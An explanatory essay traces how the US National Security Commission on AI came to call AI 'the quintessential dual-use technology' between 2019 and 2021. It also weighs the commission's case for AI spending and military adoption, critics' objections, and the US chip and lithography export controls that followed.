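# The US National Security Commission on AI's claim that AI is "the quintessential dual-use technology"

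## What the commission wrote, and how the wording changed from 2019 to 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a US federal advisory body that worked from 2019 to 2021. Congress asked it how the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) for national security and defence. In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commission called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", meaning the purest example of a technology with both civilian and military uses.

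The phrase appears near the start of the summary, in the first of two "convictions". The second is that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. From these the commission concluded that the government must put AI systems into service now and spend far more on AI. The dual-use claim also bears on which AI technology the United States should let other countries buy, and on whether armed forces should use AI models that companies built for the public. The commission took two years to arrive at this wording, and in 2019 it had thought "dual use" an inadequate description of AI.

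### The commission and its reports

Congress created the commission in 2018 through the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, the annual law that sets US military policy. The act required the commission to consider how the country could advance AI, machine learning and associated technologies to meet its security and defence needs. The preface to the commission's final report lists the subjects named in the act, including national competitiveness, investment in research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. The mandate therefore covered both economic and military questions before the commission wrote about dual-use technology.

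Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the 15 commissioners, according to a draft of the commission's first report (NSCAI, 2019). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, which opens the final report, describes the group as technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. The members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The presence of people from such companies later drew charges of conflicts of interest.

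The commissioners first met on 11 March 2019. They thought AI was changing too fast to save their advice for a single final report, so they issued an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and two further quarterly memoranda in 2020. A draft of the final report followed in January 2021. According to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), the commission submitted the finished version on 1 March 2021, after a unanimous vote. The commission closed in October 2021.

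### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

The term "dual-use" has a legal definition in export control, the rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous abilities in AI systems, quotes the US regulations, which define the term as "items that have both commercial and military or proliferation applications". Proliferation here means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles that carry them. The European Union's export control law, Regulation 2021/821, has nearly the same definition, covering items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. It explicitly includes items that could help someone build such weapons.

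Scientists and ethicists also use "dual-use" in a second sense, for research or technology that can be used for both benefit and harm. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) gives both senses, citing US export rules for the first and biological research policy for the second. The difference matters in reading the commission because some harmful uses of AI, such as voice-cloning fraud, are civilian and so fit only the second sense.

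A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is different again. It is used across most of the economy and changes many other technologies. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) list wide adoption and many follow-on innovations as two of its characteristics. They contrast such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated.

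A technology is dual-use if both civilians and militaries can use it, and general-purpose if its use spreads through much of the economy. Electricity is both, but a camera drone is only dual-use. A farmer can fly one over a field to look for dry patches, and a soldier can fly the same model over a trench to direct artillery, while banks, hospitals and publishers carry on much as they did before drones.

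*Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control, begins from the observation that "almost all technology is dual use to some degree". Trucks, radios and tinned food all qualify, so calling AI dual-use conveys little about it. The commission said more than that in both years. In 2019 it used a broader label, and in 2021 it claimed that AI is dual-use to an unusual degree.

### 2019 and 2020: a plain "dual use", with a reservation

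The initial report of July 2019 was a progress note to Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had requested the document under freedom of information law, gave its length as four pages in *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019). The partly redacted draft that EPIC later obtained covers the commission's members, its first three meetings and its plans, and does not use the term "dual-use". According to the draft, the commission had assigned academic research and commercial innovation to one working group and national security applications to another, so it began by treating the civilian and military sides of AI as separate subjects.

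In a passage on why AI matters, NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) calls AI "dual use" technology, meaning that it has military and civilian uses. The report immediately adds that "that simple dichotomy fails to capture AI's ubiquity" and instead says, "AI is really a general purpose technology."

The examples that follow clarify the reservation. Facial recognition software tags friends' photos on social media. The commissioners wrote that it can also make people safer in a society that protects civil liberties, or serve as a tool of repression, as in China. Social media, policing and censorship are all civilian uses, so dividing uses into civilian and military doesn't capture the differences that worried the commission. The commissioners wrote of outcomes that run from "beneficial and benign" to, potentially, "existentially threatening", which is closer to the benefit-and-harm sense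 of dual-use than to the one they had just defined.

NSCAI had a second reason for the broader label. It pointed out that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project". Large companies were leading the work, the algorithms were public, and AI was about to change transport, health, education and finance as well as defence. On this view the military is one user among many, and "dual-use" gives it too much weight by treating it as half of a pair.

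In 2020 the commission turned to detailed recommendations and had less reason to define AI. The letter and summary that open NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) cover research budgets, hiring, chips and mobile networks, and do not use the term "dual-use". In its July memorandum, NSCAI (2020) recommended the "discriminate use of export controls and investment screening", an early sign of its interest in export control, the field that "dual-use" comes from.

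The letter at the front of NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) uses neither of the two labels, but it does contain the idea behind the broader one. The two chairs wanted to convey "one big idea", which was that whoever wins the competition in AI will be positioned to win a much larger game, because AI speeds up every field of science and engineering. "The entire innovation base supporting our economy and security will leverage AI," they wrote. That sentence appeared word for word in the draft of the final report three months later, alongside new wording.

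### January 2021: the superlative appears

The earliest text found to call AI "the quintessential 'dual use' technology" is NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021). The introduction makes the claim without the 2019 reservation and explains that AI "can be used for civilian and military purposes". The commission's reason is that a machine that can "perceive, decide, and act more quickly" than a human, with more accuracy and in a more complex environment, is an advantage in any field.

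This reason gives the adjective some content. A truck is dual-use because armies and firms both need to move loads, whereas AI, on the commission's account, is dual-use because perceiving, deciding and acting are parts of nearly every job, military or civilian. But this argument rests on AI's generality, which the other label had already expressed in 2019. The commission had kept the substance of its earlier view and now expressed it with the label it had once found too narrow.

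In January, the commission used the phrase chiefly to warn that America's adversaries will have military AI because civilian AI is everywhere. The sentence appears in the part of the introduction on defending the country, and its reason leads directly to a forecast that governments and non-state groups will use AI for military ends. The commission then warned about proliferation, arguing that many military applications will need only modest resources because the algorithms are often accessible and the hardware is sold to consumers. As evidence that autonomous weapons were already spreading, it cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before they strike) against Armenia in October 2020.

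Some of the evidence fits the threat better than the rest. Off-the-shelf graphics chips and public algorithms show that civilian technology is within an attacker's reach. But the weapons in the Azerbaijani example came from defence manufacturers, so their use is better evidence about the arms trade than about any dual-use property of AI.

### March 2021: the executive summary

Unlike the draft, the final report has an executive summary, and the phrase appears on the summary's first page. The hyphen in "dual-use" is new, as is most of the surrounding text.

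The commission kept January's sentence about machines but changed the wording. It now described a machine's ability "to perceive, evaluate, and act more quickly and accurately than a human" as an advantage "in any field—civilian or military". The summary omits the definition of "dual-use", but the words "civilian or military" convey its meaning. "Evaluate" replaced "decide". That change may be only stylistic, but it fits the commission's statement a few pages later that a human commander or operator must authorise the use of autonomous weapons.

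The neighbouring sentences changed more. Just before the phrase, NSCAI praised AI as the most powerful tool in generations for expanding knowledge and increasing prosperity. After the sentence about machines, the January draft had predicted military use by states and other groups. The March summary instead describes the "enormous power" that AI will bring to the "companies and countries" that harness it, where the corresponding sentence in the draft had mentioned only countries. The phrase therefore supports a warning in January that others will use AI for war, whereas in March it supports the point that AI is valuable to business and the state, and the threat from China and Russia comes only in the second conviction.

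The final report is inconsistent about the broader label, "general-purpose technology". In the executive summary, the commission wrote that AI "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". In the introduction, which keeps the January draft's wording on this point, it called AI "a very different kind of general-purpose technology". In the interim report, sixteen months earlier, it had held that AI really is a general-purpose technology.

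Read charitably, the two statements of 2021 are closer in meaning. Both deny that AI resembles electricity, and "not even comparable" was probably meant as an emphatic way of saying that AI will matter more. The summary still weakens its own claim, because its next sentence uses Thomas Edison's description of electricity, "a field of fields", to describe the future of AI.

If AI is comparable to electricity, then the history of electricity is a guide to what comes next, and factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. The commission had seen something similar in AI, and wrote in January that employing it is "a slog even after the science is settled". If AI is beyond all comparison, we can't draw that lesson from history, and it is easier to argue for urgency.

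The superlative probably also occurs in the body of the final report, because Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law, cites page 22 for it, and the executive summary ends on page 14. Where the commission drafted instructions for officials, it used the ordinary term. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021), the chapter of the report that proposes an executive order on the subject, refers to "critical dual-use technologies, including AI", which makes AI one member of a class. Officials who have to write a rule need to know which technologies belong to the class, and singling out AI as the purest example doesn't help them with that.

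The commission called AI "the quintessential dual-use technology" in the draft and the final report of 2021. The interim report of November 2019 uses the term "dual-use" without "quintessential" and includes an objection to the term. Summaries commonly make the mistake of attributing the full phrase to all the commission's reports from 2019 on.

### Earlier and later uses

The plain description of AI as dual-use is older than the commission. Kania's *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (2017) appeared that July, eight days after China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI. It connected the plan with military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian and defence research. *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed the same policy and called AI and quantum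 technology "these dual-use technologies". In both, the concern was that China's civilian research would help its armed forces.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 26-author report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote that "AI is a dual-use area of technology". They explained that people can use AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, for civilian and military purposes and "more broadly, toward beneficial and harmful ends". This is more careful than anything in the commission's reports because it states both senses of "dual-use" and identifies the second as broader. It also applies the label to knowledge as well as finished systems. They urged researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on.

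It is unclear who first put "quintessential" in front of the term. The January draft is the earliest known source for the full phrase about AI, and it credits no one. This is weak evidence that NSCAI did not take the phrase from a particular person, because on the facing page it credited the comparison between AI and electricity to the computer scientist Andrew Ng. A commissioner or staff member may have coined the phrase, or it may already have been in use in Washington. All 15 commissioners approved the final text, so the claim is theirs as a body, whoever drafted it.

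Not everyone who repeated the claim kept the word "quintessential". In ASU News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2021), an interview from the week after the final report came out, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University's Global Security Initiative cited the commission for the statement that "AI is a dual-use technology" when asked why AI matters to national security. Bliss knew the report well and had contributed to a published summary of it.

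In the thesis, Bowne still calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology, and a footnote defines "dual-use" in the civilian and military sense, but the reason is different. Bowne bases the claim on the "nature and diffusion" of AI's development and applications, and leaves out the sentence about machines that outpace humans. Bowne also points out that governments paid for most earlier military technologies to meet security needs, whereas commercial firms fund and advance most AI, for civilian customers. This is arguably a better reason for the superlative than the commission's own, because it means the armed forces depend on companies that do not need their business, which is less true of trucks and tinned food. Bowne concludes that the Department of Defense must become a more attractive customer.

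## The case for a national programme of AI spending and military adoption

The dual-use claim is the first step in the commission's case for higher spending on AI, and for having the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use it within four years. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI serves civilian and military ends.
2. A machine that perceives and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field.
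3. Rivals, above all China, will use that advantage.
4. Most American AI capability sits in companies, which the government does not control.
5. The whole nation must therefore organise to lead in AI.

The commission never set out the argument in this form. In the executive summary, it stated the first two steps together in the first of its "convictions", and the third in the second conviction and the conclusion. The fourth step comes from the 2019 interim report. The fifth appears, on a different basis, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* at the front of the final report. Schmidt and Work wrote there that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and that this reality "demands comprehensive, whole-of-nation action", meaning a plan that enlists companies, universities and civil society as well as the government. They called AI dual-use two paragraphs later, as a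 reason to expect that criminals and terrorists will have it too.

The argument is missing two premises between its fourth and fifth steps. The first is that losing the civilian lead would weaken the armed forces. The second is that, without government help, companies would lose that lead or fail to build what the armed forces need. A technology can be dual-use without either premise being true. Trucks are dual-use, for example, but people don't conclude from this that a country needs a national strategy for trucks.

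In its interim report, NSCAI warned that a loss of national leadership in AI would leave US forces with inferior systems unless they bought better ones "from China or elsewhere". It also thought commercial research necessary but insufficient, because the market neglects some military needs. Military algorithms may have few labelled examples to learn from, may run where communications are intermittent, and have to withstand deliberate attack. This is a good argument for public funding, but it depends on military AI differing from commercial AI. The government would need to fund less of this research if AI were more completely dual-use.

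### The Cold War pattern in reverse

During the Cold War, new technology tended to pass from defence to commerce. Defence research produced stealth aircraft and satellite navigation a generation ahead of anything on the market, and its work on the internet and advanced microchips later helped the commercial technology industry grow. NSCAI observed in 2019 that the Department of Defense was instead adopting commercial AI for military use. Companies invested far more in AI than the federal government spent on research, and the government had limited control over how they used the results.

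The commissioners thought this reversal was a serious obstacle. AI companies often found government business not worth the trouble. In one example from the interim report, an application takes two weeks to develop, but approval to share the data could take more than six months. Approval to run the application on an existing network could take another six months to a year, and software updates several months after that.

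Michael Groen, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more optimistic about the same facts. At a joint press briefing with Work, recorded in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Groen said a "tech inversion" had put the technology the department needed "literally right across the street". The two views are compatible, since having the technology nearby is of little use to the department when it needs more than a year to approve a purchase.

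The commission saw China's government removing such obstacles. According to the interim report, China was using its policy of military-civil fusion to enlist a growing number of companies for military and Communist Party purposes. It also had a "national team" of technology firms, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which it used to promote national objectives in AI. The commission concluded that the line between civilian and military AI research in China was eroding.

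The argument depends on this claim, which is about Chinese policy rather than AI. A dual-use technology developed by civilians adds to military strength only if some institution transfers it to the military, so China's civilian AI industry is a military worry to the extent that military-civil fusion works. The interim report covers the policy's ambitions more than its results. It also advises Americans neither to copy nor to overstate the advantages that authoritarian governments may have in AI.

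### The proposals and what became of them

The largest sum NSCAI proposed was for research. It wanted non-defence funding for AI research and development to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the Department of Defense to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. The two sums presumably make up the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

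The chairs suggested perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for chip manufacturing. Their reason was that a single plant, only 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

The commission also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, this meant shared digital infrastructure, staff who understand software, and faster purchasing. The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the Vice President, to write a national technology strategy and oversee its implementation.

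Congress acted on some of these recommendations. Work told the April briefing that the annual defence act had already made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary of defense, as the commission had recommended. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, slightly more than the chairs had suggested. It also authorised larger research budgets, but Congress then gave the main science agencies much less than it had authorised, according to *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a report by the AI commission of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In 2024, a national service much like one NSCAI had proposed began giving researchers computing power and data. The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026), before the final report was published, so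 it cannot have resulted from that report.

There is less evidence of the Vice President's council. In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council, under the director of the White House science office, reported to Congress on federal AI research.

Whether the armed forces met the 2025 deadline depends on what counts as ready. The Atlantic Council noted confirmed uses of AI in American operations in Venezuela and Iran, so military use of AI had clearly gone beyond the experiments of 2019. But it found that the government's plans for adopting AI still depended on modernising its purchasing systems, a problem the commission had complained about seven years earlier.

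Spending fell far short of the research target. Doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026 would have required about $4 billion in 2023 and $16 billion in 2025. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts non-defence spending in 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion. The Atlantic Council gives about the same figure for each of the past four years, so spending was close to the schedule in 2023 and then stayed flat.

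The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists $2.8 billion in requests for AI research for 2026. Excluding the Department of War (the newer name of the Department of Defense) and its research agency, DARPA, the total is about $2.2 billion, or 7 percent of the commission's target.

Congress gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion for 2026 after the administration requested $3.9 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, so AI research probably also received more than requested. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments under the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, according to Science Societies' *USDA and NSF launch new AI research initiatives under the Genesis Mission*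 (2026). Even if all of that were new money for a single year, it would bring the total to about a quarter of $32 billion.

It's not obvious how much harm the shortfall has done. American companies still made the most capable models in 2026, although the Atlantic Council thought their lead was narrowing. This suggests that, with private investment in AI above $109 billion a year, the United States did not need $32 billion a year of public research to stay ahead in the short run. CSIS replies that government pays for early ideas that companies turn into products much later, so the harm from neglect might not show for years. That is plausible, but it is an argument for public science in general, and would hold even if AI had no military use.

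### Dominance, interests and the arms race

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has worked on military AI since the 1980s, objected chiefly to what the commission took for granted. Suchman set out six premises in an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and discussed them with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*. The premises are:

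- that military and AI dominance bring security
- that the commission was free of conflicts of interest
- that AI is a coherent technology
- that the United States is in an arms race with China
- that more money will cure AI's weaknesses
- that autonomous weapons are inevitable

Suchman answered the first argument by pointing out that the United States spends as much on defence as the next ten military powers together and has roughly 800 bases around the world. It is odd to call such a country vulnerable, and its pursuit of dominance may create the hostility it is supposed to guard against.

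The spending figures are a weak reply to the commission, which worried that AI could make existing forces less valuable. The interim report describes "algorithmic warfare", in which speed and accuracy of knowledge matter more than the size of an army or the range of its weapons. Suchman's point about enmity is harder to answer, because the commission wrote at length about the danger of losing the lead in AI but much less about the danger of pursuing it.

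Three research groups had raised this danger with the commission before it finished its work. The Future of Life Institute's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), dated 30 September, was a joint submission with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. The groups agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its commercial and military edge, but asked the commission to balance that edge against the risks of arms races, accidents, proliferation and "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict that nobody intended. They also wanted more research on AI for pandemics and climate change.

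The final report goes part of the way toward the balance that the three groups asked for. It recommends that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with competitors, state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China for similar commitments. It rejects a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor currently in American interests. But its summary offers no test for when racing has become more dangerous than falling behind, which makes that balance hard to strike.

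Suchman went further, arguing that talk of an arms race brings about the investments that make it real and turns a choice about spending into a necessity. The argument has some merit, because a report about how to win leaves little room for asking whether to compete. But China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before the commission existed, so the commission's rhetoric did not start the race.

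Suchman accepted that the commissioners from technology companies and from universities with large defence contracts arguably had the necessary expertise, but said they also had a "vested interest in increased funding" for AI. The dual-use claim makes such conflicts of interest hard to avoid. If companies hold most of the capability, a commission needs their people in order to know enough, but those companies are also likely suppliers.

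Schmidt and Work treated the commission's business members as an asset because these members knew from experience that large institutions can adopt AI. One of them, Oracle's chief executive Safra Catz, joined Work at a public event about the report (Malloy, 2021, *Can the US win the AI race with China?*).

The commissioners can still be right despite their commercial interests. The research money was not simply meant for their firms, although several of those firms sell the cloud computing that the proposed research infrastructure would have needed. Their interests matter most for judgements that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much spending is enough. Later endorsements support the case less than they seem to. The Atlantic Council's commission, for example, also called for more federal research money, but its members included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

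Michael Klare, who writes on military affairs, was more concerned about the programme's effect on American society. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he predicted that leading universities would become outposts of the Department of Defense and that military projects would take money from medicine and climate research. The commission's warnings reminded him of the weapons "gaps" of the Cold War. He thought the commission's plan to harness private companies would probably make the United States more like China.

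The proposed budget is some evidence against this, because four-fifths of the research money was for non-defence work. But the commission can't rely on that too heavily, since it says civilian AI research has military value too. The large AI budget never came. The administration's 2026 request would have cut computing research at the National Institutes of Health from about $3.0 billion to $1.8 billion, and it would have cut AI research too.

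Klare's fear that Chinese scholars would face discrimination is harder to dismiss. The commission opposed cutting scientific ties and had asked in 2019 for restrictions linked to specific threats. But it recommended tougher visa vetting, which can affect people because of where they studied or worked.

### Accuracy in war

Suchman's most testable objection is to the claim that machines will perceive and act more accurately than people. Suchman told Hendrix that, for weapons, there was no evidence for this and a good deal against it. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because the categories are stable and people can label huge numbers of examples. The categories "combatant" and "civilian" are not like this, especially where fighters wear no uniform and live among other people. Suchman also distinguished precision in hitting a target from precision in identifying it. A missile can hit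 the chosen house exactly even if the people who chose it were wrong about who lived there.

The objection no longer holds for tasks with a clear test of success. Hacking, which militaries use as well as criminals, is one such task. An attack on a program either succeeds or fails, so testers can score it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and the Atlantic Council wrote that such models were fundamentally changing global security.

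Success at hacking is weak evidence that AI can identify combatants, a task where the right answer is often disputed even afterwards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that the supposed benefits of rapid military adoption were unsubstantiated, given AI's record of inaccuracy. They also rejected average human performance as a safety standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A system could make fewer mistakes than a soldier overall and still make some that no soldier would. The operations in Venezuela and Iran show that the armed forces had a use for AI, but not how often it identified people correctly.

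The commission's claim about weapons was more careful than its general claim about machines. Its chapter on autonomous weapons said that AI could reduce civilian casualties "if properly designed, tested, and used". The commission asked for better testing at the Department of Defense and for senior officials across the government to take charge of responsible AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, it also held that properly tested autonomous weapons had already complied with the laws of war, whereas many arms control advocates do not trust fully autonomous weapons to do so. The Red Cross has called for internationally agreed limits since 2015, according to Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*.

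The commission's argument depends heavily on what "tested" means, and the commission wanted to move quickly. In 2019 it saw a benefit in deploying systems early in their development so that users' experience could improve them. Companies improve commercial software this way, but the method is less suitable for systems that select targets than for payroll software.

### A competition about values

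Work defended the programme as being about more than military power. In the letter of March 2021, the chairs called the AI competition "also a values competition". In April, Work told reporters that it was "as much a values competition as it is a technological competition". By July he had gone further, and WestExec's *Bob Work quoted in Federal News Network article* (2021) quotes him as saying that the competition is about values "at its core" and that the report is not primarily about national defence.

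If so, a better answer to Suchman's question about dominance is that the United States would want the lead to prevent an authoritarian government from setting the terms on which other countries use AI. Work gave the example of Huawei's 5G equipment, saying it allowed a country to watch its own population. In keeping with this aim, the commission's proposals included stronger oversight of government AI, more public information about its use, and redress and due process for the people it affects.

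The chairs did not put these proposals first. Their letter singles out leadership, talent, hardware and investment in innovation as the four areas for action. The two camps are also less distinct than Work suggested. The interim report counted at least 74 countries besides China that used AI for surveillance, many of them liberal democracies.

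## Export controls on a technology that civilians also use

The commission treated AI's mix of civilian and military uses as a reason for the government to spend more, but also as a reason for care with export controls. In chapter 14 of its final report, it wrote that designing workable controls that do little economic harm is "extremely difficult" because AI is dual-use and the American and Chinese technology industries are deeply interconnected. Many of the components most critical to security are also common in business. Officials therefore risk protecting too little, which gives rivals access to sensitive technology, or too much, which can stifle innovation and weaken the United States' position.

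The commission still wanted export controls, but it proposed to leave most AI technology unrestricted and restrict a few machines that China needed and could not easily build.

### Why item-based controls fit AI badly

The US Commerce Department can control exports of civilian goods in two ways, as Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025), a law journal article. Item-based controls cover products on a published list, which describes them by their technical features. A company may need a licence to export a product that fits one of these descriptions. End-use controls restrict how a product is used or who receives it, and they can apply to products that appear on no list.

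A control list suits goods such as precision machine tools, because officials can specify the accuracy at which a tool becomes good enough to make weapon parts. AI software rarely has such a threshold. The code that helps a warehouse camera count boxes can also help a drone count tanks. In 2019 the Commerce Department was considering controls on computer vision, speech recognition and language processing, and NSCAI warned in its interim report that "the multi-use nature of AI" would not fit neatly with item-based controls.

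"Multi-use" is a better word here than "dual-use". If AI had one civilian use and one military use, a list could probably separate them.

The interim report also listed public code among the reasons AI is hard to control. Computer scientists expected one another to publish their research, so knowledge of AI had spread further than knowledge of nuclear weapons or stealth aircraft. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) describes a similar problem across modern technology, where many products depend on widely shared platforms that are hard to protect without harming everything built on them.

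In 2019 the commission leaned toward closer scrutiny of end uses and end users. It admitted that this would take more staff and be difficult for software. The government was not well prepared for either kind of control. A 2018 law had told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, and by March 2021 it had not named any. Its expert committee on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020, according to NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed companion to chapter 14.

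### What the commission proposed

In the blueprint, the commission judged that controls on AI algorithms would probably be ineffective, because the algorithms are widely available and used commercially. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could make the United States less competitive overall. It chose to target chipmaking equipment instead. Advanced AI runs on advanced chips, and the commission had found in 2019 that about 90 percent of the equipment industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

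The main targets were two kinds of lithography machine, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make the most advanced chips, and argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines make somewhat less advanced ones. All three countries would adopt "presumptive denial" for sales to China, meaning they would refuse a licence unless there was a strong reason to grant it. The policy would also cover specialised parts for EUV machines, such as mirrors and light sources. The commission expected the policy to hold back new factories in China and complicate repairs in existing ones. It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips.

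Allied cooperation mattered because Chinese buyers could otherwise turn to Dutch or Japanese suppliers. The commission thought that unilateral US controls would hurt American firms and push research abroad without making much difference to China. It had little hope for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum on dual-use exports, which works by consensus and includes Russia. It also recognised that allied companies would lose Chinese sales, and hoped that new chip factories in the United States, supported by its proposed subsidies, would make up for some of those losses.

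For AI chips themselves, the commission proposed a much lighter rule. American firms could go on selling their most powerful chips to China if they certified that the buyers would not use them for mass surveillance or other designated human rights abuses. Every quarter they would tell the Commerce Department how many chips they had sold and to whom. But a seller can certify in good faith and be wrong, since the buyer can resell the chips or put them to another use. The commission conceded that end-use controls would not stop a determined adversary, but hoped they would deter American companies from knowingly helping with abuses.

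The blueprint includes a draft executive order with a three-part test for any new control:

- It should target a choke point where it affects rivals' security capabilities more than American industry.
- It should have a clear strategic aim, and take account of how long a rival would need to build its own version and at what cost.
- It should have the cooperation of allies who can make the same thing.

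The draft order also says that controls are meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks", a modest standard that matters for judging what happened later.

### A vision algorithm, an AI chip and a lithography machine

To keep a Chinese company from building a drone that recognises armoured vehicles, American officials could try to restrict exports of the vision algorithm, the chips used to train it, or the machines that make those chips.

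Controlling the algorithm would achieve very little because the drone maker can download a good one. The rule would mostly burden American researchers who publish such code. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop where people make specialised tools. The specialised tool here is a model already trained to recognise armoured vehicles. Controlling that model makes more sense because its owner has a commercial reason to keep it private. Flynn thought existing rules already covered most such cases.

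A chip is easier to control than an algorithm because it can't be downloaded. But the same chip trains models for hospitals and online shops, so the American manufacturer loses civilian customers when exports are banned. A drone maker targeted by the ban might still get chips through a third country, or rent time on them there. Chinese chip designers would pick up some of the American firm's lost business.

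The lithography machine passes the commission's test most easily. When Flynn wrote, a single firm made a few dozen of the most advanced machines each year, at $116 million each. Officials can keep track of machines that large and rare, and a rival would find them very hard to copy. But the control works slowly, because it doesn't affect chips the drone maker already owns and matters more as those chips become outdated.

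Lithography machines are as dual-use as chips, since the factories that buy them make chips for phones as well as for armies. They are a good target for export controls because they are scarce. The commission's proposal listed few products, but it was broader than it looks because a country without these machines cannot make advanced chips for civilians either.

### American controls since October 2022

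In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began a series of controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has expanded them since, though "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The equipment controls resemble the commission's proposal. The chip controls went further, requiring licences for chips that the commission would have let companies sell with a certificate and a quarterly report.

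The resemblance does not show that the commission was responsible. In 2019 the US government had already pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling an EUV machine to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Flynn recommended equipment controls in February 2020, a year before the commission's final report. Flynn thanks Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, in the paper, so Flynn's advice and the commission's were probably not independent.

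The United States also relied less on agreement with its allies than the commission had wanted. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, American rules that cover foreign-made goods effectively stopped ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced equipment to Chinese customers. The Netherlands and Japan also introduced their own controls in 2023, so the restrictions combined cooperation with American pressure.

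In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in different tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The rule was far broader than anything in chapter 14. The commission had worried about the theft of trained models, since a thief gets an essentially finished product, but it proposed to address this through better cybersecurity at research institutions.

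The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights.

The rule that withdrew it, in force since 19 November 2026, also tightened the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip can rent one in a foreign data centre, and BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the limits on physical shipments this way. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate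 parent is in one. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the sale. This deals with one weakness of the commission's certificates, which recorded only what the seller expected at the time. BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that they would end up elsewhere.

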